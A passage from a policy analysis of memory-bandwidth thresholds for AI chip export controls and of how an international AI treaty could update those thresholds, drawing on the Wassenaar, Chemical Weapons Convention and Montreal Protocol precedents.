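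A comparison of quality also leaves out quantity. CXMT may make LPDDR5X as good as Samsung's but not make enough of it for every Chinese phone and accelerator, especially in a shortage. Foreign packages would then still help Huawei by freeing Chinese ones for accelerators. To address this problem for processors, Moolenaar proposed a second limit that would keep China's total AI computing power, including that of chips it makes itself, at or below 10% of the US total. A similar cap on all LPDDR in China would restrict phones, and although a cap on only the memory in accelerators would avoid this, BIS could not enforce it on accelerators that Huawei builds in China with Chinese memory.

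For GDDR7, the rolling threshold would have the opposite effect. As long as no Chinese company makes GDDR7 in quantity, the threshold would be set at the level of older graphics memory, and the rule would cover the memory in every GDDR7 gaming card. A government could prevent this by setting the threshold at the level of the best memory China makes at scale or the best memory in common consumer products, whichever is higher. If the threshold were based on pin speed, this change would also exempt nearly all the GDDR7 now in AI cards.

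### Changing a threshold in a treaty

Under an AI treaty that included China, a threshold based on China's technological lag would make little sense, because the same limits would apply to every member. The threshold would have to follow changes in consumer products and in the memory that dangerous AI systems need. Members would also have to agree on each change, and some would gain from delay. A country that exports phones would want the limit raised quickly, and a rival with no phone industry could demand something in return for its vote.

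The Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, works by consensus among 42 countries. Since Russia, one of its members, invaded Ukraine in 2022, the members have struggled to agree on new controls, and the United States and several allies have introduced some outside the arrangement. They can do this because the arrangement's lists are not legally binding, and they would have less freedom to act alone under a binding treaty.

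The Chemical Weapons Convention has a faster procedure for technical changes to its annexes. If its executive council recommends a change and no member objects within 90 days, the change is approved. A single objection sends it to a conference of all the members. Even so, the first additions to its lists of chemicals, which covered the Novichok nerve agents, were proposed in October 2018 and took effect in June 2020. Consumer memory would improve by about 24% over a delay of that length, about 20 months.

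Under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed countries can tighten the limits on substances already listed. The change then binds every member, including those that voted against it, so no single country can block a revision. However, governments may hesitate to join a treaty on AI if others can later tighten the limits on their chip industries.

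Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel meet regularly and that regulators have the power to change limits quickly. They point to the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update the Act's computing thresholds without a new law. They would not use memory speed as the main trigger for a pause, because memory measures are more complex and variable than a count of operations. A technical body that managed a memory threshold would therefore have to maintain both its numbers and its definitions, such as whether bandwidth includes LPDDR6's error-checking bits.

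JEDEC has much of the expertise needed to set the threshold but could not set it itself, because its members include the companies whose products the treaty would restrict. A body of government experts could take evidence from JEDEC and set the threshold using a formula in the treaty. The treaty's members could let this body change the threshold by up to a third, enough for one generation of consumer memory, and decide on larger changes themselves.

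The treaty would also have to specify what happens if the body cannot agree. If the old threshold stays in force, a country can block a revision until ordinary gaming cards need inspection, and use the disruption as leverage. If the threshold rises automatically by 14% a year, a country that wants weaker controls only has to prevent a decision. The automatic increase is riskier for safety, because members can lower the threshold later but cannot easily recover memory that companies sold in the meantime.
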